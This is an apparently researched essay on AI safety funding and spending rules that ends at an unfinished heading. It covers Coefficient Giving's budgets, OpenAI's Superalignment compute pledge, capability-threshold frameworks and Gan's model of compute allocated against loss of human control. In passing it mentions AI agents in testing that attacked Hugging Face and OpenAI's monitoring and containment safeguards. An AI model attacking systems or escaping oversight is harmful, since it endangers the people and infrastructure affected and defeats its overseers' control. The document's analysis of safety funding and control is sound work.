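Rosenberg's best public example is a call for new AI benchmarks. In late 2023, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for tests of how close AI agents were to doing consequential real-world work, and it had made $25 million in grants by the time it closed the call in July 2024. Its reasoning drew on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where people who broadly agreed about benchmark progress still disagreed about the danger. Harder benchmarks might settle that disagreement, because a high score should make a skeptic take the danger more seriously and a low score should reassure someone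 who expects a catastrophe soon. Rosenberg says he was told that the tournament played a role in the decision.

This is decent evidence that forecasting research influenced a budget, though the influence came from its finding about benchmarks and not from a probability of catastrophe. It is much weaker evidence that the research improved the budget. The tournament was only part of the inspiration, and the $25 million paid for more measurement, which helps only if it improves some later decision. Open Philanthropy also recognized that such benchmarks might speed up the development of dangerous AI, but judged that the benefits were larger.

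The same funder, now Coefficient Giving, closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026. The fund had given out $15.9 million in 2025, according to a commenter on Abramovitch's essay. Coefficient Giving still makes important forecasting grants through its other funds, including the one for transformative AI, so the closure only weakly supports his view. Forecasters may now have to show that their work is a better use of the money than, say, security research.

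### Which forecasts can change a decision

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI forecasting tools, which closed in February, uses a sensible test of relevance: whether a forecast helps someone decide what to do. If a candidate's chance of winning an election rises from 45% to 60%, most people have no reason to act differently, even if the election matters enormously. The funder expects conditional forecasts, such as forecasts of emissions under a particular carbon tax, to be more useful.

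For the trustees, the equivalent is a forecast of what their money would achieve. They turned down the last $80 million of the largest proposal because they expected it to lower the chance of extinction by only 16 in 10 million, and it needed 20 to match malaria nets. Suppose that 16 is the average of two equally likely cases, 4 and 28. If a study showed which one is true, the trustees could fund the work only if it was 28, which beats nets by 8 in 10 million, or 6,400 expected lives. There is a 50% chance of that, so the study would save 3,200 more lives on average. Saving that many with nets would cost $16 million, so the trustees could pay up to that much for the study. The figures are invented, but they show how a forecast about results can be worth far more than one about dates.

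Such a study may be impossible, whereas a forecast of AI's arrival can at least draw on benchmark trends.

A grantmaker at Founders Pledge, who is also a superforecaster and was giving a personal view, doubts that any important institution would act differently on a 63% forecast than on a 65% one. The grantmaker still sees a case for some forecasting work. Founders Pledge had paid to start a forecasting practice at a think tank on international security, and most people the grantmaker consulted about it thought the process mattered more than the numbers. To produce a forecast, people have to settle on a precise question and find out where they disagree. The trustees could get some of that benefit in an afternoon by each writing down a probability before they discuss the budget.

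Public forecasts can also help people decide whom to trust. A forecaster who runs a yearly survey of AI predictions made this point in a comment on *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, the LessWrong version of the essay. The forecaster runs the survey to show how fast AI is moving compared with what people expected, and who predicts it best, and doesn't intend the predictions to guide important decisions directly. So far the results don't help much with the trustees' main uncertainty, because people who expected AGI before 2030 have predicted about as accurately as people who expected it later.

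### Work that suits any date

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think the field spends far too much time on timelines. They argue that a plan is too fragile if it has to change whenever a company releases a new model, and that funders should choose work that would be useful whether AI arrives in three years or fifteen.

People often make the mistake of dropping a project because it won't finish before the median date for AGI, as though everything after the median were worthless. Suppose a project would do 1 unit of good in its first year, 2 in its second, and so on up to 5, while a quicker alternative would do 2 units every year. AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within three years, with the same chance each year if it hasn't already arrived, and work counts only if it is done before AGI arrives. Someone who treats the median as a fixed deadline would count 6 units for each project.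 But over five years, the slower project does 6.7 units of good on average and the quicker one 5.3.

Small changes in the date also make little difference to some policies. If a government needs to prepare for mass unemployment, it needs much the same laws whether it has five years or seven.

But work that is good under any timeline isn't always the best choice. The trustees could split their $20 million between the fast and slow plans. If each half did exactly half as much good, they would get 8 units whenever AI came, which never beats the better of the two plans. With diminishing returns, the first $10 million in each plan does more than half the good that $20 million would, so the split might yield 8.5 units. That would make it the best choice when the chance of AI coming soon is between 17% and 50%. The trustees could ignore new forecasts within that range, but outside it they should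 still pick the fast plan or the slow one.

The split also depends on when AI comes, because research on current machine-learning methods is worth more if that is soon. Timing matters to a campaign for a pause as well, since it affects how quickly the campaigners should spend their money and whom they should try to persuade. If the key decisions come before January 2029, the present US administration will make them, and campaigners should put more effort into persuading Republicans. If they come later, Democrats may matter just as much.

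The argument for robust work is therefore strongest when forecasts change often but only slightly. Cook's figures also suggest that such updates are nearly worthless. The argument is weaker when a forecast changes from five years to twenty, because that could reasonably alter what a funder pays for.

### What would count as evidence

To show that a forecast changed its budget, a funder needs a record of what it planned before the forecast arrived. The trustees could write down in January that they will follow the fast plan unless the chance of AI within five years falls below one third. If a forecast in June puts that chance at 20% and they switch, anyone can see why. Without the January note, they might credit the forecast for a change they already wanted to make.

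A funder with several grant panels could give the forecast to a random half of them. If those panels divided their money differently from the others, the forecast would be the likely cause. An economist who commented on Abramovitch's essay is planning a randomized trial of how forecasts affect decisions.

It is harder to show that the new budget was better, because nobody can observe a catastrophe that didn't happen. Funders would have to look at earlier signs, such as whether a defense was ready when AI systems acquired the skill it was meant to counter. A few years later, reviewers who don't know which panels saw the forecast could judge this for both funded and rejected proposals.

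Testing whether forecasts improve funding decisions would require many comparisons. Suppose each panel with a forecast is paired with a panel without one, and the panel with the forecast makes the better choice in 60% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A standard statistical test would need about 190 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A single foundation might take many years to make that many comparable decisions, so several funders would have to pool their records. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers already predict how their own grants will turn out, which would be a useful start.

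An independent reviewer could read the confidential case files and report whether a company changed its policy because of a forecast, without revealing the policy. At present, the Forecasting Research Institute mainly shows its case studies to its funders, who have an incentive to believe that they spent their money well.

One of the clearer examples in the debate comes from animal welfare. A commenter thinks that research on how hard it would be to produce cultured meat led donors to make better use of millions of dollars, because they had good alternatives such as campaigns against cages for hens. Another commenter replied that the research may have moved people's beliefs in the wrong direction. Settling the disagreement would require knowing what the donors had planned to fund and whether cultured meat turned out to be as hard to produce as predicted.

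## How funders have changed their spending as capabilities advanced

Coefficient Giving used to employ researchers who studied when transformative AI would arrive. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, it published long reports by Ajeya Cotra on AI timelines, by Tom Davidson on how quickly progress could accelerate, and by Joe Carlsmith on whether advanced AI might seek power at humanity's expense. All three left in 2025. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger writes that he may rebuild a research team, because turning a good theoretical paper into a plan for making grants takes a lot of work.

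Timelines research probably mattered most to the decision to enter the field. When Karnofsky explained in 2016 why the organization was making AI risk a priority, he gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years. He wasn't predicting that it would come soon, but hardly any other philanthropists were working on the problem. The forecast didn't determine how much the organization spent. Berger recalls that a lack of talent and of clear strategy held back the early grants. One of them, in 2019, was $250,000 for a students' side project that became MATS, a training programme for safety researchers that now takes around 100 people at a time, several times a year.

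### A sixfold increase in two years

In 2024, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and bringing people into the field. It committed $351 million in 2025 and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Forecasters did not expect this much spending. In *How much money will Open Philanthropy grant towards AI risk reduction*, Charles (2021) asked Metaculus users to forecast the total for 2025. The final estimate, from 23 forecasters, was $75.5 million. The actual figure was more than four times that, if it covers the same kinds of grant as the question. Even Berger warned in March 2026 that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, since his staff might spend their time starting new organizations that could absorb more money later.

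The head of the programme gives several reasons for the increase, and they affect the budget in different ways.

| Stated reason | What it is evidence about |
| --- | --- |
| Rapid progress in AI capabilities | When transformative AI will arrive |
| AI agents that write software | When transformative AI will arrive |
| Unprecedented revenue growth at AI companies | When it will arrive, and how rich future donors will be |
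| The programme head's own daily use of AI | When it will arrive, though only weakly |
| A possible wave of new donors | How quickly safety organizations need to grow |

According to Berger, Coefficient Giving's technical team also noticed in early 2025 that better models were making experimental safety research easier. Researchers were now held back less by a lack of promising approaches than by a lack of money and colleagues. The team called for proposals, and its giving rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. Capability progress raised the budget because each dollar could achieve more, and it would have done so even if everyone's timelines had stayed the same.

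Part of the growth was not specific to AI. Coefficient directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, up by more than 50%. If those figures were exactly $1 billion and 50%, giving outside the AI portfolio grew by about 30%, compared with 109% for the AI portfolio. In 2026 the organization is also greatly increasing its grants for global health and farm animals. A richer main donor who wants to give faster and the prospect of other donors joining in explain these increases better than shorter AI timelines do.

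Whether spending has kept pace with capabilities depends on the indicator. In percentage terms, spending has grown far faster than the Epoch Capabilities Index, but that comparison isn't meaningful because the index has an arbitrary zero. METR's time horizon has a real zero, and with a doubling time of 131 days it grows 47-fold in two years. Spending has grown far more slowly than that.

It is fairer to compare how the pace of spending and the pace of AI progress have changed. Coefficient's AI spending grew 2.1-fold in 2025 and will grow at least 2.8-fold in 2026, while Epoch's index kept rising at about the same rate. Steady progress can still be a reason to spend more if the funder had expected a slowdown. Berger admits that at the start of each of the last few years he half expected progress to tail off, and each year it didn't. He was also struck that people with short timelines had predicted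 events much better than he had. A funder who had expected the trend to continue would have learned much less from Epoch's index.

Berger himself points out that expecting the recent past to continue is how bubbles form. He also jokes that timelines seem to get longer in the summer and shorter in the winter.

The forecast explains the speed of the spending better than the amount. Most grants now need approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated them, and the $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute came through 12 days after the first conversation. A funder who expected transformative AI in 2060 would have little reason to move so fast. But the programme head thinks most of the work is worth doing even if timelines are long, and the forecast gives no reason to choose $1 billion over $500 million.

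### One team for short timelines

Coefficient hedges by having one team plan for short timelines while the others work by theme. In March the short-timelines team, led by Claire Zabel, was still hiring and sorting through possible projects, so the thematic teams must have made most of the grants behind the 2025 increase.

Berger's plans for 2026 also suggest that he was not planning only for an early date. He expected some teams to spend the year starting organizations that could grow substantially in 2027 and 2028, and said that if he had to choose, he would prefer this to a larger total that year. Someone convinced that the important decisions would be over by the end of 2027 would be unlikely to make that choice.

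### Too few people to give the money away

The programme head says that staff time is the main limit on what the organization can achieve. Coefficient was already short of staff when it was called Open Philanthropy. At that time, *New roles on my team* advertised technical safety jobs as part of a drive to fill more than 20 posts. Favaloro, who made technical safety grants there, later agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its giving. He added that when his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start.

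According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, other major funders report the same shortage of grantmakers. It quotes Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient, who expects a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. At those rates, directing the field's estimated $1.8 billion for 2026 would take 18 to 60 grantmakers, and doubling that amount would take as many again. Muehlhauser says that when Coefficient hires one fewer person, the money they would have directed usually sits in an account for another year. This is not independent evidence, because Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours and both were trying to attract applicants.

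More grantmakers wouldn't solve the whole problem, because somebody also has to run the projects. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, a post from Coefficient, reports that most activities that would help have no significant project working on them, and that funders don't get promising applications for them. The gaps include policy work in important but neglected countries and security software for AI companies.

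Some people who give smaller grants see the opposite problem. In *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*, an independent grantmaker complains that many of the best cheap projects go unfunded while huge sums go to prestigious ones of doubtful value. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), who has advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund three times, writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he struggled to find worthy applications in 2021. By 2025 there were more good ones, and many had outgrown what the fund could support.

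Both accounts can be true. If it takes two weeks to investigate a grant of any size, a $50,000 grant takes 400 times as much staff time per dollar as a $20 million one. A funder with $1 billion and too few staff will pass over small projects that a foundation like the trustees' could easily investigate. One full-time grantmaker could probably handle the trustees' $20 million proposal, while the $100 million proposal might need up to three.

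The shortage of staff to review grants also weakens the link between forecasts and spending. A funder whose AI timelines shorten by five years can't double its grants next month if nobody has time to read the applications. It can start hiring, and its spending will rise a year or so later.

### Other funders looking at the same charts

Philanthropic spending on AI safety has grown about 200-fold in nine years. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites an estimate of about $9 million for 2017, and this year's figure is $1.8 billion. The 2025 total was probably about $550 million, so giving is on course to more than triple this year. But individual funders have behaved very differently.

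| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion | Funder's expectation in September |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million | About $350 million | Estimate that doubles the first half of the year |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | About $250 million | Estimate from grants so far and overall plans |
| Macroscopic Ventures | About $30 million | $100 million | Funder's plan |
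| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $35 million | $20–40 million | Funder's plan |

Coefficient's figures leave out some of its policy grants, and 80,000 Hours estimates Coefficient's 2025 total at over $400 million. The Longview estimate is uncertain because Longview mostly advises wealthy donors, and one large donor can change a half-year total. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, plans to give $1 billion across all causes in 2026, and the AI share of that is a guess.

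All five funders could read METR's chart, so capability evidence alone can't explain why one increased its spending almost sixfold and another hardly changed. How much money a funder has seems to matter more than what it predicts. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who worries about extinction from AI and wants strict limits on its development, finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It may give less in 2026 than in 2025, though he also supports a new fund, Lightcone Commons, that expects to give $20 million. The OpenAI Foundation gave nothing to AI safety in 2025 and may now be the third-largest funder, presumably because it has a great deal of money and has begun to spend it.

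Smaller funders sometimes use timing to justify their spending. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a call for proposals that closed on 23 October, offered around $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. The foundation warned that time to do this is running out and promised most applicants an answer within eight weeks.

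Governments mostly act through their own institutes, which makes their spending hard to compare with grants. That spending also depends on politics as much as on any forecast. In June 2026, two members of the US House of Representatives presented a draft bill that would strengthen and fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, as part of a bargain in which companies would escape many state laws. Leicht's *The Flood* describes the center as embattled. Private grants can make government work easier. According to 80,000 Hours, many of the people governments hired when they set up AI safety institutes had gained their experience in projects funded by philanthropists.

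### Donors who own shares in AI companies

The new donors whom Coefficient expected are starting to appear. Anthropic's shares began trading this autumn at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that the seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their holdings, worth $112 billion at the opening price. Anthropic is also putting 5% of its shares into a fund for the public good. Before the listing, Sophia and Sultan's *Anthropic, Musk outline dueling approaches to AI-era philanthropy* valued that stake at $75 billion to $100 billion. At the $1.5 trillion valuation, it is worth $75 billion.

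Those are one-off totals, not yearly budgets. In September, Berger predicted that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI went public (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Most of it will go to causes other than AI safety. At least one Anthropic founder, for example, is about to donate to a savings scheme for American children. But if only 5% of $37 billion, the low end of another estimate, went to AI safety, the extra $1.85 billion a year would be enough to double current giving to the field.

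This forecast about money may be more useful to the trustees than another forecast about AI. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until next spring, so a project that needs money in January may have few other funders to ask. The same project might have several offers by the end of 2027.

A sudden increase in funding can also do damage. Leicht argues that Washington has only a handful of AI safety advocacy groups, and that they mostly think alike. If newly rich donors give them large sums, he thinks opponents may organize against them and politicians may avoid the subject altogether. He would rather see donors fund a wider range of groups, which takes time to build.

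AI progress now makes people more worried about AI and also makes those worried people wealthier. Safety spending would therefore rise with capabilities even if no funder had ever read a forecast. It would also fall if that wealth fell, and Stan describes outside scrutiny of AI companies as becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations".

Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter on his draft shared a 10% estimate from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, both have large financial stakes in AI. Another commenter wondered whether this exposure matters, since safety funding might be worth much less after a crash.

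That is a reasonable reply if the crash happens because AI has stalled, although researchers would then lose their funding just when they had more time to finish their work. But a crash could have other causes. Chen mentions that a government might shut down one company in favor of another's system, and the danger might then be as close as ever.

### A four-hundredth of the data center budget

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, mostly on data centers and the chips inside them, according to Tom's Hardware. Philanthropists may give $1.8 billion to AI safety, which is about 0.25% of that amount.

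Ratios like this probably show that money for more safety work exists. People often use them to argue that the world spends too little on safety, but this ratio would double if the four companies halved their building plans, even if nobody did any more safety research. The two figures also cover different things. Data centers serve advertising, video and office software as well as AI research, and the $1.8 billion leaves out what AI companies spend on safety themselves.

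Even a ratio of comparable figures wouldn't show how much spending is enough. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power between making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. A regulator limits how much service customers may lose. In the model's baseline, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, the same limit allows a cut to 14%.

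The most that customers could give up is the same in both cases, but the resulting reduction is 24 percentage points in one and 11 in the other. These numbers depend on Gan's assumptions about how well safety research works, which nobody has measured. A trustee who knew only what share of computing power went to safety couldn't tell which case applied, let alone whether a larger share would be worthwhile.

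### Have funders overestimated AI progress?

Some critics think that safety funders have convinced themselves that AGI is near. They argue that nobody knows how a mind works or what kind of machine could match one, so research on today's models may teach us nothing about the systems that eventually matter. They compare it to studying the rule-based AI programs of thirty years ago, which would have told us little about current models. On this view, a modest grant fifteen years from now, when it is clearer how AGI will be built, might achieve more than a billionaire's whole fortune would today.

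This objection is serious. If transformative AI arrives in 2045, a dollar invested at 5% from 2026 would have grown to about $2.50 by then, while research from 2026 would have kept only 57% of its value at the rate of decay that Cook and Corlouer assumed. For a grant that produces only research papers, waiting could be more than four times as good, at least if the sum is small enough to spend well all at once. If the critics are right that the eventual systems will look nothing like today's, the old research would be worth even less.

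The case for waiting is weaker for grants that build something lasting. MATS started with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff, and says that over 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety and security. If Open Philanthropy had waited for more certainty, there would have been fewer trained people to hire when it wanted to spend $1 billion. The example shows that a speculative grant can be well timed, but Berger picked it from hundreds of grants, so it doesn't show that early grants usually work out this well.

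Critics who say that nobody can predict AGI fifteen years ahead can fairly object to confident forecasts of 2028, but they can't be confident that 2028 is too early. If the date is that uncertain, a funder should give some weight to early dates, which is roughly what Coefficient does with its separate team.

So far, Berger and most of the experts and superforecasters who predicted benchmark results have underestimated AI progress. Some skeptics have since moved their forecasts earlier. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, Rodriguez mentions the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who earlier this year thought superintelligence was most of a decade away but recently suggested that AI might match the best human researchers within a couple of months.

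A change of mind is weaker evidence than a correct prediction, and most of the correct predictions concern benchmarks. The critics' best evidence is Naam's figures on OpenAI's internal work, where the length of task that agents complete reliably has hardly grown. If he is right, funders have read the charts correctly but expect too much from them.

If forecasts overestimate how fast AI will advance, as critics charge, that undermines some advice more than it undermines Coefficient's budget. Rodriguez urges everyone who can help to change careers now, because 2027 could be the last year in which people can make a difference. Someone who leaves a good job in global health on that basis loses a lot if AI takes until 2045. A foundation that pays Epoch AI to collect data for three years loses much less, since people will want to know how fast AI is improving for as long as it keeps improving.

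## Spending rules tied to capability thresholds

The trustees could write a spending rule now, without first deciding whether funders have overestimated AI progress, and let later events determine how much it pays out. A simple rule would commit a fixed share of the endowment every year, such as the 2% that the $20 million proposal represents, whatever the charts show. Another kind of rule would raise spending, or require particular safeguards, when AI systems reach a stated capability. AI companies have tried both kinds of rule.

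### Fixed shares

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

The team lasted less than a year. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never provided the 20% and that its leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips. A New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1% to 2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety*.

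OpenAI later described the pledge as a commitment to AI safety in general. It had said in the announcement that it expected many teams to contribute, so one team's small share doesn't prove that the company broke its promise. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how much compute every team used.

They would also need to know what the promise meant. Quartz reports that one person told Fortune OpenAI never made clear whether it meant 20% a year for four years or 5% a year. The words "secured to date" matter even more, because they tie the pledge to the computing power OpenAI had when it made the promise. If a company's computing power doubles every year, it has 16 times as much after four years, so 20% of the original amount is then only 1.25% of the total, and 5% is about 0.3%. A pledge meant to keep pace with capabilities has to be a share of current computing power.

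In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others called in the journal *Science* for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes. Anthropic put only 6% of its research computing power into safety in a sample week in July 2026, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If the share that went to safety in July was typical, safety received about $360 million of that. A third of the total would be about $2 billion in six months, or $4 billion a year, more than twice what philanthropists worldwide may give in 2026. A change in the share one company spends on safety could therefore matter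 more than anything the trustees do with their own money.

The 6% comes from labels that Anthropic's staff applied as best they could for one week. The company manages its chips as a single pool and doesn't plan their use by type of work. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can count as safety work or product development, so a company that had to reach a third could get partway there by relabeling existing work.

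A fixed share requires no forecast and gives researchers a budget they can plan around. But it stays the same whether the newest model is harmless or can break into hospital computer systems.

### Safeguards that start at a threshold

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the companies reduced them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) explains that these thresholds could be based on capabilities, estimates of risk, existing safeguards or how people use a model. Most company frameworks rely heavily on capabilities, although capabilities are an imperfect measure of risk.

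These frameworks specify what a company must do once a model reaches a given capability level. The company has to pay for those measures, but the frameworks usually don't set a budget.

OpenAI's framework has a "High" and a "Critical" level for cyber capabilities. OpenAI first treated a launch as High in February 2026, when it did so as a precaution for GPT-5.3-Codex. In August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September it classed Astra as Critical. According to Axios, OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber capabilities.

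That summer, OpenAI said its new safety monitoring added about 20% to its computing needs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If that means 20% on top of the computing it monitors, monitoring uses one sixth of the combined total. This is close to the share OpenAI had promised Superalignment, but monitoring protects people only while it runs, whereas research can protect them for years.

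OpenAI also paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company as saying that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. The attack on Hugging Face had shown those risks a month earlier, so the threshold doesn't fully explain the extra spending.

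A threshold that applies only when a company releases a model would not have covered the agents in that attack, because they were still in testing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out safeguards to contain models during research, to test and monitor them during internal use, and to prevent misuse after release.

Anthropic's policy now gives the company more discretion. The company used to promise to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate, but the version in force since February 2026 relies on published safety plans and risk reports. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company still sometimes slows down. It disclosed in its stock market filing that it delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing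 reveals about its soaring revenues*. But with an exception for close competition, the promise gives outsiders much less to plan around than the original did.

### How danger and knowledge grow in Gan's model

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how a company should divide its computing power during the most dangerous period of AI development, from when AI can automate coding until it outperforms top human experts. In the baseline, this period lasts 18 months if the company goes at full speed, with 50% of its computing power on capability research, 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers. Total computing power doubles every six months.

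The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. If *F* is the level of capability and *S* is safety knowledge, the danger per month is

[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × pace of progress] × *e*^(−*S*)

The first term is the danger of running a system at that level for another month, and the second is the danger of training a stronger one. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an earlier paper with the same model, compares these to mountaineering, where each day spent high up and each stretch climbed is risky.

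Both terms rise with capability, and Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the capability increase. That half passes quickly because stronger models speed up research. In Gan's equations, capability reaches the halfway point at about month 15, so most of the danger falls in the last three months.

Safety knowledge reduces every later danger by the same proportion. Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power and comes, for example, from studying models already in use. The rest grows with the square root of the share of computing power used for safety, so raising that share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

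Suppose a discovery cuts all later danger by 20%. If researchers make it at the start, it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 67%. If they make it halfway through the rise in capability, it applies to only three quarters of the danger, and the chance falls to 69%. Early safety work also takes less away from customers, because the company then has fewer chips to divert and its models are less useful.

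### Why a late increase does little

Gan caps customers' lost service at 11.5% of what they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth. The table shows what different safety schedules achieve within that limit. The three late starts follow from the same equations but aren't in Gan's paper.

| When the safety share is above 5% | Safety share in that period | Chance of catastrophe |
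| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | – | 75% |
| From month 15 | 29% | 72% |
| From month 12 | 21% | 69% |
| From month 6 | 17% | 63% |
| Throughout | 15% | 58% |
| Until about month 12 | 26% | 52% |
| Until about month 15, falling in steps | Over a third at first | 51% |

The best schedule for safety spending starts high and falls as capability rises, though most people would expect a rule tied to capability thresholds to do the opposite. A company that waits until its models are halfway through their rise in capability and then spends heavily gets almost no benefit, and even spending a constant share throughout works far better.

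A spending rule can still be tied to a capability threshold, because the 18 months start at one, when AI can automate coding. A rule that raises safety spending at that point and lowers it later would match Gan's best schedule. But the company would have to recognize that moment when it came and be ready to spend immediately.

The case for starting high also depends on debatable assumptions. In the baseline, old safety research stays fully useful for much stronger models, and all danger ends after the 18 months. Learning depends on the share of computing power devoted to safety, so researchers learn no more from a 10% share when the company has eight times as many chips. In earlier economic models, including one by Jones, society shifts resources towards safety as it gets richer, partly because extra consumption matters less to people who already have plenty.

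Coefficient Giving's technical team noticed in 2025 that safety work may also get easier as models improve. Gan calculates that this could reverse the falling schedule only if safety research became more than three times as productive over the 18 months, which is plausible with AI agents doing much of the work.

### Customers or capability research

The schedules in the table take computing power from customers. Taking it from capability research instead slows progress, which gives researchers more time to learn before each new level of danger, but also keeps the company at each level for longer. In the baseline, the extra learning matters more than the extra time at each level, and computing power taken from capability research cuts 25% more danger than the same amount taken from customers.

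But slower research also makes customers wait longer, both for better models and for the chips that capability research will no longer need once the climb in capabilities is over. Whether this makes research the worse place to take computing power from depends on how many of those chips customers could use. If customers could eventually use more than 63.5% of all computing power, the computing power for safety should come from their share now. Below that level, some should come from capability research as well.

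As safety spending rises, more of the cuts also fall on research. Customers with little computing power left lose a lot from each further cut, while a company loses fairly little by slowing its research. Halving the research share for the whole period delays the finish by only about four months, because computing power keeps growing and progress depends on its square root.

The answer also changes if capability research starts with more than 64% of computing power, because each cut then causes less delay. Paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026, and Gan concludes that such a company should take computing power for extra safety work from capability research. That conclusion is plausible but not certain, since the remaining 73% or more includes free users, internal use and some safety research. Gan also cites an estimate that about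 half of OpenAI's spending on computing in 2025 went to research, which would put OpenAI below the 64% threshold.

### What the 75% depends on

The fall from 75% to 51%, like the one from 25% to 14%, comes from a scenario. Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion paper, says that such numbers "are not estimates" of the risk of catastrophe. If the risk at full speed is 10% or 5%, the medians in the large survey of AI researchers, the same schedule lowers it to 5.3% or 2.6%.

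The effect of early safety spending depends on how productive safety research is, so a cut in risk of a third to a half may not hold from every starting level. Gan chose the productivity of research to fit another judgement from the same example, that a careful regime, represented as a 12-month pause, would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. The model therefore assumes that safety research works well and calculates the best way to use it. If research were only a quarter as productive and the underlying danger stayed the same, the risk at full speed would be 98%, and a constant rule would still leave it at 97%.

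The model also has only one company. Competitors appear only as a 12-month limit on how late any capability may arrive, and they never react. The working paper hasn't been peer reviewed. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the code, and reports checking all of the output. The error in Jones's paper is a reason to have someone else check Gan's work too. Recalculating from the published equations does give the same figures for a constant share and for the two-step schedule.

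### Choosing a share without knowing whether research works

Gan also considers a regulator who has to set the shares before knowing how well safety research works. The regulator uses minimax regret, which doesn't require any probabilities. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice one could have made with full knowledge. The regulator finds the largest possible regret for each option, then picks the option for which it is smallest.

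The trustees could apply minimax regret to their fast and slow plans. The fast plan's largest regret is 2 units, because it does 7 units of good instead of 9 if AI comes late. The slow plan's largest regret is 4 units, because it does 6 instead of 10 if AI comes soon. Splitting the money does 8.5 units of good whether AI comes soon or late, so its largest regret is 1.5 units. The trustees would therefore split the money under minimax regret.

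The method suits people who can't agree on probabilities, but it ignores any evidence they do have. For example, a trustee who is 95% sure that AI will come late should choose the slow plan, but the method doesn't take that confidence into account.

Gan considers 13 cases that differ in how safety research works. In some, it is unusually weak or strong, while in others old knowledge becomes less useful as models get stronger, or the danger continues after the 18 months. For each case, Gan finds the best constant shares and compares them with the shares the uninformed regulator would choose. In the ten cases where safety work doesn't speed up capability research, the regulator's choice raises the risk by at most 0.15 percentage points.

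A constant rule has little downside in those cases because the regulator already knows how much loss of service it can accept. The safety share determines how much service customers lose, whether or not the research succeeds. Even if research proves weak, the best amount of it for a fixed loss of service is still roughly the same.

This changes if safety work also improves capabilities. Customers then get better models sooner, which makes up for some of the service they lost, so the regulator could have diverted more computing power to safety within the same limit. If the regulator doesn't know this in advance, the risk can be as much as 5.9 points higher.

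In this exercise, learning whether safety research speeds up capabilities could remove the largest regret, but learning whether the research is weak would not reduce it. This holds only because Gan has already fixed how much customers may lose. For trustees deciding how much to spend in total, how well the research works is close to the most important thing they could learn.

The regrets are also small only compared with other constant shares. In the baseline, a constant share leaves the risk almost 7 points higher than the schedule that starts high and falls. A constant rule is therefore a decent choice for a regulator who can't adjust the shares later, but it can add considerable risk when adjustment is possible.

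### Designing a trigger

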